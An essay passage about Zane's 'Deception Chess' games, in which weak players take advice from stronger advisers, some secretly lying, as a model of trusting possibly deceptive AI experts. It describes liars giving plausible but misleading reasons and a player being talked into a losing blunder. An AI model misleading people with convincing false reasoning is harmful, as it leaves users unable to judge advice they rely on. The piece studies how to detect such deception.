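An explanation gives the player something to judge besides the verdict, but it may not solve these problems. In November 2023, a LessWrong contributor called Zane tested whether explanations help, using human advisers in a game called *Deception Chess*. A weak player faced a stronger chess program with the help of three advisers, all better than the player. One adviser was honest and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose. Neither the player nor the advisers could consult an engine, because the advisers had to explain their own reasoning or invent some. Zane intended the game as a small model of people taking advice from AI systems that have more expertise than they do and may be deceiving them.

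In the first game, the player, Alex, had an estimated rating of 800–900, and the program, Komodo 12, an estimated 1200–1300. The advisers were rated up to about 1500–1600. Alex won in two and a half hours, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer, one of the lying advisers, was the honest one.

Alex had concentrated on judging moves instead of people. The advisers often suggested good moves that Alex wouldn't have considered, and Alex found recognising them much easier than thinking of a move alone. Based on the estimated ratings, Alex's expected score without help was only about 5–15%, so the win is some evidence that the advice was useful, though Komodo also gave away several pawns.

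One exchange shows that a plausible reason can be a poor guide to whether a move is good. On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended moving the queen to d5. Aphyer, a dishonest adviser, also thought this was the best move, so he tried to mislead Alex by warning that the queen might get trapped there. Alex chose a safer square. An engine later showed that the danger was real and that Aphyer had accidentally prevented a serious mistake. Alex later rejected a good pawn move from Zane because it looked like a trick.

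The second game had a different result. Max, a newcomer to chess, faced a weaker version of Komodo with three advisers rated around 1900 on Chess.com, two of whom were lying. One of the liars urged him to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder, but time was short and Max took the rook. White captured his queen and gave checkmate 11 moves later. Max was sure afterwards that the adviser who had recommended the capture was lying, and once he learned that there were two liars, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

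Alex won even though he misidentified the honest adviser, and Max lost even though he identified the liars. Two games are too few to show how often people will be fooled, and Max's trouble with chess notation and the clock may explain much of his defeat. The wider gap in skill probably mattered too. Max couldn't follow discussion of positions more than a move or two ahead, so the advisers had to appeal to general principles, and the honest one found it harder to defend his suggestions.

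A language model explaining a chess engine's moves can give reasons as convincing as Aphyer's, even though the engine has no motive to mislead anyone. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible reasoning can make people credit a machine with superior knowledge and defer to it more. An explanation could therefore increase a player's trust without making the advice better.

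An explanation is most useful when it contains a claim that is easier to check than the verdict. When Aphyer warned only that "the queen may get trapped", Alex had to choose which of two advisers to believe. If Aphyer had added that Black could check with the bishop on e3 and then retreat it to d4, Alex could have set up those moves and looked for the queen's escape squares. That test would have worked equally well whether or not the adviser was honest, and whether the warning came from a person or an engine.
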